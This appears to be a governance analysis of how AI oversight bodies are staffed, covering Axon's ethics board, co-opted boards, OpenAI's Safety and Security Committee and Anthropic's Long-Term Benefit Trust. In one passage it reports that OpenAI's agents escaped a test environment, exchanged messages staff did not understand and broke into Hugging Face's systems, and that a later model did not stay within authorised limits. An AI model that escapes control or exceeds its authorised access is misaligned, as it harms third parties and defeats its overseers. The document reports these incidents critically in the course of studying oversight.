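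The nine members who resigned wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had always known they were only advisers and had seen Axon reject their advice before. This time, they wrote, the company had rushed ahead and bypassed its commitment to consult them. Axon halted the Taser drone project. Smith called it "unfortunate" that members had left before the company could address their technical questions, while Friedman accused him of "jumping over the head of the board", according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

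Axon seems to have chosen its board members fairly well, since most of them were willing to resign on principle. Only two of the nine who resigned, Friedman and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, were among the original eight members. Perhaps letting members suggest their own colleagues produced a tougher board, but this is weak evidence because other founding members may have left before 2022.

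The conditions attached to the seats failed. Axon had promised to involve the board at the earliest stages of a new product, but the members could do little about a broken promise except leave. After they left, the company was free to set up a replacement. Its new Ethics & Equity Advisory Council had 11 members in the United States and seven in Britain.

A candidate for an advisory seat could ask for a waiting period in the charter, such as 30 days between the council's advice and any public announcement. The company could still ignore the advice, but the members would have time to argue their case inside the company. The charter should also allow members to publish their objections if they lose, and prevent the company from shortening the period without their consent.

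### What research on "co-opted" boards found

These cases are too few to show how much it matters when a chief executive influences the choice of overseers. There is far more data on ordinary company boards. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) covers companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US listed companies, from 1996 to 2010.

A director is "co-opted" if they joined the board after the current chief executive took office. Chief executives usually have some influence over nominations, so co-opted directors may feel loyal to the person who helped bring them in. A board's co-option is the share of its directors who are co-opted. If six of a board's ten directors arrived after the chief executive, its co-option is 0.6.

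The average was 0.47. By the usual definition, 69% of directors were independent, but about half of the independent directors had joined under the current chief executive.

Coles and colleagues then asked whether co-option made boards less likely to force out a chief executive when the company did badly. Companies often describe a dismissal as voluntary, so the researchers counted a departure as forced if the chief executive was under 60. They measured performance by the company's stock return over the past year minus the market's return. The table gives their estimates of how strongly forced departures depended on performance. A negative number means poor returns made a forced departure more likely, and a number near zero means returns hardly mattered.

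| Co-option | On a ten-member board | Link between returns and forced departures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 (the average) | About 5 co-opted directors | −1.331 |
| 0.79 (one standard deviation above average) | About 8 co-opted directors | −0.476 |
| 1.00 | 10 co-opted directors | −0.092 |

Having about three more co-opted directors, meaning directors appointed after the chief executive took office, was associated with an almost two-thirds weaker link between company performance and chief executive turnover. The overall share of independent directors had no significant effect on that link. Chief executives with more co-opted boards were also paid more, without a closer connection between pay and performance, and their companies spent more on physical assets such as buildings and equipment. Boards with more independent directors appointed before the chief executive took office showed the opposite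 pattern.

Co-option rises the longer a chief executive stays, so the results might reflect long service rather than co-option. Coles and colleagues adjusted for this by removing the part of co-option that length of service explained. The weaker link remained, although for the basic measure it was significant only at the 10% level, a fairly lenient standard. They also looked at companies that had to add independent directors after stock exchanges changed their rules in 2002. Those appointments raised co-option for a reason unrelated to the chief executive's performance, and the results were broadly similar.

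In the same regressions, higher co-option went with a higher chance of a forced departure at any realistic level of returns. The estimates therefore show that forced departures had less to do with performance under co-opted boards, not that these boards dismissed fewer chief executives overall. Co-option may go with more forced departures partly because it builds up during a chief executive's time in office and so tends to be high near the end.

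*The bright side of co‐opted boards* presents evidence that co-option encourages innovation, because managers worry less about losing their jobs if a risky project fails. That could be good for shareholders. At an AI developer, however, a chief executive who feels secure may take more risks with a release as well as fund unusual research.

Co-opted directors, who owe their seats partly to the current chief executive, have become more common in US companies since 2002, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act was passed in 2002, and stock exchanges then began to require more independent directors. A rule that makes a company find new independent directors can increase the number who are co-opted.

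This research may not apply to safety decisions. Coles and colleagues studied dismissals, pay and investment, and a director who is generous about the chief executive's salary might still refuse to approve a dangerous model. They studied full boards with the power to fire the chief executive, which an advisory council doesn't have. Their data covers only listed companies and ends in 2010.

The measure works especially badly at founder-led companies because it depends on when directors joined, not on who chose them. At Anthropic, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell would both count as co-opted because co-founder Dario Amodei was already chief executive when they joined, even though the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills their seats. A close friend whom a founder had put on the board would be classified the same way.

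For a safety council, counting the members whom the current chief executive nominated or approved makes more sense than applying Nasdaq's independence test. If Harrow's chief executive personally chose three of its five council members, a majority owe him their seats, even if all five pass the Nasdaq test. Harrow should publish who proposed each member alongside the members' names.

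## How OpenAI's directors choose their safety committee

At OpenAI, a board of directors chooses the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) from among its own members. Directors have legal powers that the advisers to Google and Axon lacked, and the chief executive cannot dismiss them by himself. But the chief executive, Sam Altman, sits on that board, and most of its other members are also directors of the company that the committee oversees.

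### The chain of appointments

The board belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Its directors make three kinds of appointment.

1. They choose new Foundation directors. *Non-profit motives*, an article from November 2023, reported that the nonprofit's bylaws let a majority of directors add or remove a member.
2. They appoint the directors of OpenAI Group, the commercial company. The Foundation can do this because it holds a special class of shares, Class N, and only the Foundation's board can decide to give those shares up.
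3. They choose which Foundation directors sit on the SSC.

The Foundation's board chooses its own members, and the state attorneys general who supervise it do not approve candidates. On its website, OpenAI names the directors but does not explain how the Foundation finds or compares candidates.

The Foundation had eleven directors after Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. Nine also sit on the company's board: Altman, Bret Taylor (who chairs both boards), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince. Christiano and Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, do not.

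If OpenAI Group released a model that the SSC had blocked, the Foundation could replace the company's directors. If a simple majority decides, six of the eleven Foundation directors would have to agree. Even if Kolter and Christiano voted in favour, the other four votes would have to come from people who sit on the company's board. Altman also has a vote, and none of the conditions that California attached to OpenAI's restructuring stops him from voting on who joins the SSC.

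### Who filled the seats after November 2023

The board that dismissed Altman in November 2023 had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI. The other three were independent: D'Angelo, who co-founded the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. Sutskever and the three independent directors voted to dismiss Altman.

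Four votes were enough to remove the chief executive in 2023 only because three directors had left earlier that year and nobody had replaced them. On a board of nine, the four would have needed a fifth vote. A charter can prevent this by requiring a majority of all seats, including empty ones, to remove someone. That rule would have protected the chief executive in 2023, and it would equally protect the chair of a safety committee from removal by the few directors left on a shrunken board.

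*Non-profit motives* described the board as answerable only to itself, which was meant to help it resist investors who wanted quick profits. But if the staff had carried out their threat to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, the board would have governed a company with almost no employees.

Under the bylaws, only sitting directors could fill a seat, so the departing directors had to accept their own replacements. Taylor, the new chair, was a former co-chief executive of the software firm Salesforce. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him and D'Angelo on the board. The employees' letter had suggested both Taylor and Will Hurd, a former congressman and one of the three directors who had left the board earlier that year, but Hurd did not join. Altman got his job back at once but did not regain his board seat.

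The board of three then added Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Fidji Simo as directors in March 2024 and brought Altman back to the board, according to an OpenAI post listed by the news aggregator PulseAugur. Since then Altman has been able to vote on every new director, including all later members of the SSC.

Altman and D'Angelo are the only current directors who were on the board before Altman became chief executive in 2019. The other 9 of the Foundation's 11 directors joined later, which gives the board a co-option of about 0.82 by Coles and colleagues' measure, well above the average in their sample. But the measure can mislead here too, because Taylor and Summers got their seats in a negotiation that required the outgoing directors' consent.

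### The committee's membership since 2024

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024, the same month the leaders of the company's Superalignment team resigned. The first version could only make recommendations. Besides Altman, it included senior technical staff, who were reviewing safety work they or their colleagues had done.

| Date | Members | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman, Altman and company technical staff | The board creates the committee to make recommendations |
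| August 2024 | The same directors, plus Nakasone and Kolter, and company technical staff | An AI safety researcher joins |
| September 2024 | Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman | Altman, Taylor and the staff leave, and the committee gains the power to delay releases |
| October 2025 | The same four | The chair may no longer sit on the company's board |
| September 2026 | The same four, as far as is public, plus Christiano | A second member has no vote at the company |

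Altman's departure from the committee in September 2024 was the most important change, because a committee that can stop a release should not include the executive who decides on it. O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* that people saw Altman's exit as giving the committee more independence. The board made this change voluntarily, more than a year before the restructuring agreements, and could presumably reverse it the same way.

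Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He researches the safety and robustness of AI systems, and in 2023 his team showed that software could automatically find ways round the safeguards of large language models. When he joined the board, OpenAI (2024) also listed him as chief expert at the engineering firm Bosch and chief technical adviser at Gray Swan, a startup specialising in AI safety and security. Committee members with a tie like the one to Gray Swan should recuse themselves whenever the startup's work comes before the committee.

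For two years Kolter was the committee's only AI safety researcher. Nakasone, a retired general who ran the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, brought expertise in security. Seligman is a lawyer and former general counsel of Sony. If Kolter had recused himself from a decision, no other member could have supplied his knowledge of how to test a model. Christiano's appointment gave the committee a second member with that knowledge.

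D'Angelo has a business interest in OpenAI's releases. He runs Quora, whose Poe service gives users access to AI models, and Not For Private Gain described Poe as a major OpenAI customer. A delay to a popular new model could affect his company's product. The model seat specification for Harrow AI rules out certain investments, and D'Angelo's position is a good reason to add large customers to that list.

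The committee does not seem to have changed again by December 2026. In June, Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) still listed D'Angelo and Nakasone as members. Readers may want to check the names with the Foundation, because OpenAI normally announces who joins its boards but the committee's membership is harder to follow.

### Conditions set by California and Delaware

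Delaware's attorney general, like California's, set conditions for not opposing OpenAI's restructuring. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

Both states require the SSC to remain a committee of the nonprofit. Its chair must be a Foundation director and may not be a director of the company. Kolter was to remain chair at first, and O'Brien noted that the California agreement named only two people, Kolter and the state's attorney general.

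Both states gave the chair "full observation rights", which let him attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives everything the directors regularly receive, and any further information they get about safety and security.

These rights entitle the chair to see only what the company's directors see, which may be less than what its employees know. If engineers find a problem and executives never tell the board, an observer at board meetings will not hear about it either.

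The company also promised the California Attorney General that it would give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and other support the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the company and the Foundation disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC could use this promise to get its own analysts and direct access to test results if a majority of the Foundation's directors supported the request.

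The committee also has what the California agreement calls "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. A contract between the Foundation and the company was to define that right. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that first defined the committee's authority. Without these documents, outsiders cannot tell whether a release needs the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee objects. Like quorum rules, this determines what happens when members are absent, divided or short of time.

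The two states also wanted more separation between the boards, but they worded the condition differently. Within a year of the restructuring, Delaware required at least two Foundation directors, counting the SSC's chair, to be off the company's board. California required "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. (NFP is the agreement's abbreviation for the nonprofit.)

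Christiano joined about seven weeks before the deadline. He and Kolter make two, which meets Delaware's condition as worded. California's condition is less clear because it depends on what "current" means. If it meant someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano would not count, and one of the existing directors would have to leave the company's board. OpenAI's description of its plan supports that reading, because it said a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. If "current" meant someone in office at the deadline, Christiano would count. In announcing his appointment, the OpenAI Foundation linked it to the commitments made to the two states but did not say that he filled this seat.

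California left most other questions of membership to the directors. Its agreement with OpenAI sets no minimum size, required expertise or terms of office for the committee. It doesn't protect members from removal or bar Altman from rejoining as an ordinary member, and only the chair has to be someone who isn't on the company's board. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but not of changes to its membership. The directors could therefore replace every member, including the chair, without telling the state first, as long as the new chair wasn't on the company's board.

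Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each, given by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. It would be better for the Foundation to choose the trainers, since the training is meant to remind directors that their duty is to the mission rather than to private interests.

The conditions have legal force, so the rule on the committee's chair is harder to break than a promise in a company's own charter. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reported that both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court, and under the California agreement a San Francisco court would hear any dispute.

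### Paul Christiano's appointment

The Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to the SSC on 9 September 2026. Axios's *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the Foundation and the company, but he is only an observer on the company's board.

Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The Foundation did not say whether he still owned any OpenAI shares from his time as an employee. Readers would need to know this to judge whether he has a financial interest in the company.

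He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests advanced AI models, and he is keeping that job. In his government work he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Without the recusal from evaluations, someone who oversees safety at OpenAI could be judging a competitor's model for the government.

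Christiano's recusal means that CAISI loses his help with evaluating models, which is one of the things he knows best. The recusal also doesn't address what he may already have learned about other developers' unreleased models. He will have to keep that information to himself at OpenAI.

The Foundation announced no matching recusal for his work on the SSC. He might need one if, for example, the committee had to respond to CAISI's criticism of an OpenAI model, or if the company were in a dispute with the Department of Commerce, which includes CAISI. One of his employers would then be on the other side. A written rule agreed in advance would spare him from deciding each case under pressure.

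In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and described these figures as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model. He hoped to help reduce the risk from inside, and said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

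Altman and his fellow directors chose an overseer who had serious doubts about the industry and said so publicly on the day he started. This counts against the idea that a board that picks its own members will choose only people who agree with it. But the board chose him after a summer of serious security incidents, when it had a strong reason to appoint someone critics would trust. It also gave him one of five votes on the committee and one of eleven on the Foundation's board.

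An appointment like this can make a company look safer before anything has changed. Christiano seems to have seen this risk, because he asked the rest of the world to judge OpenAI and other developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The same standard is useful for any oversight body with impressive members.

### What the committee has done

In November 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the SSC had ever halted a release or required changes to one, saying its proceedings were confidential. The public learned more in May 2026 only because he had to testify in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

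Kolter told the court that, besides the two formal requests for a delay, the committee's questions and requests for data before a final review had held models back many other times. He reported no pushback from the company. His account is the best evidence that the committee has influenced releases, and he gave it in a court case, where a false statement could have had serious consequences.

In his testimony, he did not tell the public which models were delayed, how long the delays lasted or what the committee's reasons were. The lack of pushback might mean that executives respect the committee, or that they gave up little by agreeing to its requests. Delaying a model for three days to finish a report tests the committee's power much less than delaying it for three months while a competitor launches its own.

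The most serious failure of the period happened during testing in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain describes several warning signs, starting in May, when a team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

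It isn't public whether anyone told the SSC about these events at the time. The committee has the authority to review how OpenAI develops and releases models, so such incidents fall within its remit. But its members are part-time directors who cannot act on warnings they don't receive, and the company's staff did not recognise how serious these warnings were. OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing its investigation of the attack.

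The committee's part in the release of GPT-6 Astra is also unclear. OpenAI had classed the model as having critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its own risk framework, before it began the release in early September 2026. The way OpenAI divides these decisions suggests that management approved Astra and the committee did not block it. OpenAI has not published a vote or any conditions the committee set. Christiano played no part as a member, because he joined several days after the release began.

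*OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch reporting, described the SSC as having the final say over releases such as Astra. It added that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, and that OpenAI had not answered a question about his view of the company's response.

Later that month OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* says that the company held the model back itself and that the SSC may oversee such decisions.

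Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is a sign of caution at OpenAI, but it is not evidence that the SSC works. The executives may have made the decision on their own, or they may equally have expected the committee to refuse to approve the release, in which case its power mattered even though it went unused. Outsiders can't tell which happened unless OpenAI publishes when the SSC reviewed the model and what it recommended.

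A short public record would solve much of this problem without exposing technical secrets. For each major model, it could list the date of the committee's review, the number of members who took part, the result and any recusals. If a full account would help attackers, the committee could publish it six months later. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to include similar information in its first annual mission report, which its agreements with the states require.

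Independent testers provide another source of evidence. According to the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November 2026 with four outside organisations to assess its models from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, was to send a team of six for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed from the reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Zvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised evaluators in September. The assessors can check claims about models, but their role does not include checking how the SSC reaches its decisions.

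The committee also needs employees who are willing to bring it bad news. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the SSC and two other OpenAI bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They denied leaking information to the press and said their dealings with outside experts had followed the company's norms at the time. This is only their side of the dispute. Whoever is right, the committee should have its own confidential channel for staff, as Axon's ethics board did with its ombudsperson.

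### Members who are also company directors

Critics argue that the SSC cannot be independent of a company that most of its members help to direct. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

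Kolter's later testimony about two requested delays weakens Weissman's claim, at least about releases. But the objection about overlap doesn't depend on that history, because it concerns what happens when the same people have to do two jobs.

A hypothetical company, Harrow AI, has a structure like OpenAI's. On Monday, a director approves a budget that relies on $2 billion of sales from a new model in the spring. On Thursday, she sits on the safety committee, where the testers ask for four more months. She has a reason to refuse even if nobody bribes or threatens her, because a delay would mean admitting to the colleagues who approved the budget with her that it was wrong.

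Commercial ties can add to the pressure. Before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six directors, out of the Foundation's ten, who had business links to OpenAI or its market. Vélez and Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the financial companies Nubank and BNY, which are OpenAI customers. Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. But only one SSC member, D'Angelo, was among the six, so the committee looks less conflicted than the board that chooses it.

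OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". If two separate boards disagreed about every major decision, the company might be slow to act in an emergency. Directors also see the company's budgets, plans and internal disputes and can question executives regularly, while an outsider who meets the company four times a year may not know what to ask.

OpenAI's defenders can also point out that, by law, its directors may consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide a matter of safety or security. In the Harrow example, a director under this rule would have the same duty on Monday as on Thursday if the budget raised a question of safety. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign against the restructuring, called this duty and the SSC's power to halt a release the two "silver linings" of the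 change, according to Obsolete.

The legal argument is good but depends heavily on what counts as a safety or security issue. Releasing a dangerous model clearly counts. Cutting the testing budget by a fifth, or promising customers a launch date, could look like ordinary business to the directors and still leave the SSC with less time and worse evidence. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it decides which issues count. Even a clear duty is hard to enforce, because a director who was thinking about the share price can always give a safety reason for her vote.

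The argument about access is weaker, because a person can see the papers of OpenAI's company board and attend its meetings without being a director. Kolter and Christiano both do so as observers. They have no vote on the company's business, but an overseer of safety hardly needs one. They still vote at the Foundation, including on who sits on the company's board.

A committee that relies on observers may miss information, because company directors may discuss a difficult subject privately before a meeting or talk less freely when an observer is in the room. The California agreement gives the chair a right to attend formal meetings, but no agreement can ensure that directors include him in their private conversations. Having one or two company directors on the committee may therefore be worthwhile for the information they bring, as long as they cannot control its decisions.

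The committee members who also sit on the company's board can probably outvote the others at present. If the four earlier members have all stayed, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman hold three of the committee's five seats, a majority under a simple voting rule. OpenAI could change this without a new law or agreement. If Nakasone or Seligman left the company's board but stayed on the Foundation's, three of the five members would have no vote at the company. Both were already Foundation directors in October 2025, so the move would also remove any doubt about whether OpenAI had met California's condition on a second director.

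## How Anthropic's trust chooses trustees and directors

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) choose most of the company's directors, but no trustee is a director, so Anthropic avoids the overlap that critics object to at OpenAI. Judging the arrangement requires looking at how both trustees and directors are chosen, because trustees who were friends of the chief executive would probably pick directors he liked.

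### The founding trustees

In 2021, soon after its founding, Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the agreements for its Series A, an early investment round. The committee was not due to elect its first director until 2023. Anthropic used the time to consider candidates and to have lawyers, including John Morley of Yale Law School and a team from Wilson Sonsini, look for weaknesses in the design.

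By 2023 the committee had become a trust with five seats. Anthropic announced that its own board had chosen the first trustees after a year of searching and interviewing:

- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became the chair
- Kanika Bahl, head of Evidence Action, a global health charity
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center
- Jason Matheny, head of the policy research organisation RAND
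- Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity linked to the effective altruism movement

The board said it had looked for thoughtfulness, strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits. It did not mention distance from the founders, and Christiano had been their colleague. All seven co-founders used to work at OpenAI, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, and Christiano led alignment research there until 2021. Someone who has worked with the founders may know which questions to ask them, but may also find it harder to oppose them. A separate formation committee, which Schuett and colleagues recommend, would at least have given the choice to other people.

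### How trustees choose their successors

Trustees serve one-year terms, and sitting trustees elect future ones. They own no shares in Anthropic and are independent of its management and investors, according to Anthropic (2026).

CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reported in January 2026 that the trustees select new members "in consultation with Anthropic". The company's 2023 description of the trust did not mention consultation, which may be a new rule or an existing practice that Anthropic had not described.

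Consultation can mean different things. Suppose Harrow AI had a trust like this one, and its trustees wanted to add a researcher who had publicly criticised Harrow's testing. They could ask the chief executive whether she had a conflict of interest they had missed, ask him to suggest candidates before they drew up their own list, or drop her because he said she would be difficult to work with. Outsiders would learn only who got the seat, so they could not tell which had happened.

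The trustees have good reason to consult the company, because it knows its suppliers and investors and can spot conflicts that the trustees would miss. They could get this information with less risk by drawing up their shortlist first and then accepting written comments only on conflicts and security. They could also disclose who first suggested the person they chose.

The public evidence doesn't show how much influence Anthropic has over the choice of trustees. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, praised each of the three trustees who joined in 2026, but a company president would do that no matter who had chosen them.

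The one-year term is an unusual choice for a body that needs independence. Harrow's retired judge was vulnerable because the chief executive could refuse to renew her appointment. An Anthropic trustee depends on fellow trustees for renewal, which is much safer. But the group is small. If three trustees are in office and a simple majority decides, two of them can end the third's service without cause by letting the term expire. A trustee who often disagrees with the others might therefore have reason to worry.

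If a trustee stops doing the work, short terms let the others find a replacement within a year without having to prove neglect. Shah has served since 2023, so the trustees evidently can re-elect one another.

### Who has served on the trust

| Date | Change | Trustees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic's board names Shah, Bahl, Christiano, Matheny and Robinson | 5 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work | 4 |
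| April 2024 | Christiano leaves to work for the US AI Safety Institute, a government body | 3 |
| 2025 | Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, joins | 4 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, joins as Bahl's and Robinson's terms end | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joins | 4 |
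| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves to work for Anthropic | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joins | 4 |

The trust last had five members in December 2023. When Bernanke joined, the company planned to add one more trustee, according to NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust*. Cuéllar left the next month, which opened a second vacancy. Stubbs filled one of the two, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists no further trustee appointments up to 10 November 2026, when the company began presenting its shares to investors.

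Critics reasonably call these appointments slow. More than a year passed between Matheny's departure and the next new trustee's arrival. This is partly because the trust recruits prominent people, who have other jobs or get offered them. Of the five trustees who have left, only Bahl and Robinson left at the end of a term. The founding search took a year, which is as long as a new trustee's first term.

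A self-renewing trust can prepare for vacancies by keeping a shortlist of people it has already interviewed and asking departing trustees to stay until a successor arrives. It also needs a deadline for filling seats. If a seat is still empty after, say, 120 days, a person or institution the trust has named in advance, such as a retired judge or a university, could fill it from the shortlist.

The membership has moved away from Anthropic's original choices. When the trust elected Stubbs, the other trustees were Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke, and the company's board had chosen only Shah. The newer trustees also tend to have different backgrounds from the founding group. Three of the first five ran charities, while most of those who have joined since are known for their work in national security, the courts, central banking or physics. Trustees who choose their successors can therefore choose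 people unlike themselves, though the evidence here comes from only four elections.

### What the trust can do with Class T stock

The trust's control over directors comes from a single share of Class T stock. Anthropic created this class in 2023 and gave all 1,000 shares to the trust. In September 2026 the company combined them into one, according to loops. The trust's power did not change, because nobody else owns any Class T stock.

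The trust uses this share to elect the Class T directors, who hold four of the board's seven seats. Anthropic told investors in its registration statement that the share generally carries no other votes. The share also pays nothing, so the trust would not gain if the company rushed out a profitable model.

The trustees cannot order Anthropic to delay a release, and they have no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If they thought the company was about to release a dangerous model and the directors would not stop it, they would have to work through the board:

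1. The trustees vote to remove one or more Class T directors.
2. They elect replacements who take the danger more seriously.
3. The new directors win a majority of the board.
4. The board orders a delay or replaces the chief executive.

Appointing new directors could take weeks, even if the trustees already had candidates in mind, whereas a company can release a model in a day. The power to appoint directors is therefore better suited to correcting a year of carelessness than to stopping a single bad decision.

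An overseer who can act only slowly needs information early, including reports on a model well before its launch. Anthropic must notify the trust in advance of certain major actions, and loops gives two examples: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. Under earlier versions of its safety policy, the company also sent trustees its reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it.

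The indirect route also makes a sudden dismissal of the chief executive less likely. After OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, worried investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He said it could not, according to TIME. Anthropic's directors also have a legal duty to weigh stockholders' interests, while OpenAI's board had no duty to increase profits. But Class T stock would not stop Anthropic's employees from threatening to leave, as OpenAI's did, if the directors removed a popular chief executive.

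*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes Class T stock as the trust's right to elect directors. The number it could elect grew as time passed and as the company raised money, and Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years.

Anthropic gave two reasons for delaying the trust's power to choose a majority of the board. It wanted a chance to correct an untested structure before the trust became powerful, and it thought young companies often work best with few people involved in decisions. The drawback is that the company trained and released several generations of models before the trust had its majority.

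### The directors the trust has chosen

| Director | Background | Joined | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of the software company Confluent | 2024 | Resigned in May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | 2025 | Lead independent director |
| Chris Liddell | Former White House official | Early 2026 | Safety and risk committee |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | April 2026 | Safety and risk committee |

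When Anthropic announced that Liddell was joining the board, it did not say who had appointed him. Loops concluded by elimination that he held one of the trust's seats. In the April 2026 announcement, Anthropic said that the trust's appointees made up a majority of the board. This supports the conclusion, because they could only have reached four of seven if Liddell was one of them.

The trust's appointees held a majority of four for about a month. Kreps resigned in May, which left them with three of the six occupied seats. According to loops, he probably left because of a conflict of interest. The trustees still had not replaced him in early October, although they could do so without a vote by investors or founders. The registration statement describes Class T directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board. That wording counts vacant seats, so it can be accurate even when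 the trust's appointees hold only half of the occupied ones.

It is harder to tell whether the trustees were slow to begin with. Anthropic originally planned for the trust to choose its first director in 2023, and Kreps joined the board in 2024. Directors chosen by the trust became a majority about a year before the final deadline in 2027. But the trust could also gain seats when Anthropic reached funding milestones, and the company has raised large sums, so the trustees may have been entitled to a majority much earlier. In 2023 Anthropic did not publish the amounts or dates that would settle this.

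Replacing directors could become more complicated later. KSL.com's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms once most of the co-founders have left and their special voting stock is gone. Delaware law normally protects directors on such a board from removal without cause, so any company that copies this design should state clearly in its certificate of incorporation that the trust can still remove its own directors mid-term.

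### Expertise on the trust and the safety committee

Anthropic's filing describes the trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Fontaine's expertise is in national security, Bernanke's in public policy and Shah's in social enterprise. None of the four trustees in office in the autumn of 2026 had made a career of AI safety research. The last trustee who had was Christiano, who left in April 2024. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the trust still looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

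The trustees' main job is to choose directors, and they don't need to test models themselves to do it. Amodei praised Stubbs for following the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field", which a good overseer needs to be able to do. Stubbs helped to show that the universe's expansion is accelerating, a result few physicists expected, and he belongs to JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government.

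But the trustees still have to be able to recognise a good safety expert, and so far they have not put one on the board. Their four choices were two technology founders, a drug company executive and a former government official. Either the trustees did not look for a safety researcher, or they preferred someone else each time. Anthropic employs many safety researchers, so the trustees may have thought the board lacked people who had run large organisations. That would be reasonable for the first two or three seats.

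In October 2026, the only members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust put both on the board and neither works for Anthropic, so the committee is less tied to management than OpenAI's first safety committee was when Altman sat on it. Narasimhan also knows an industry where companies must show regulators that a product is safe before they sell it.

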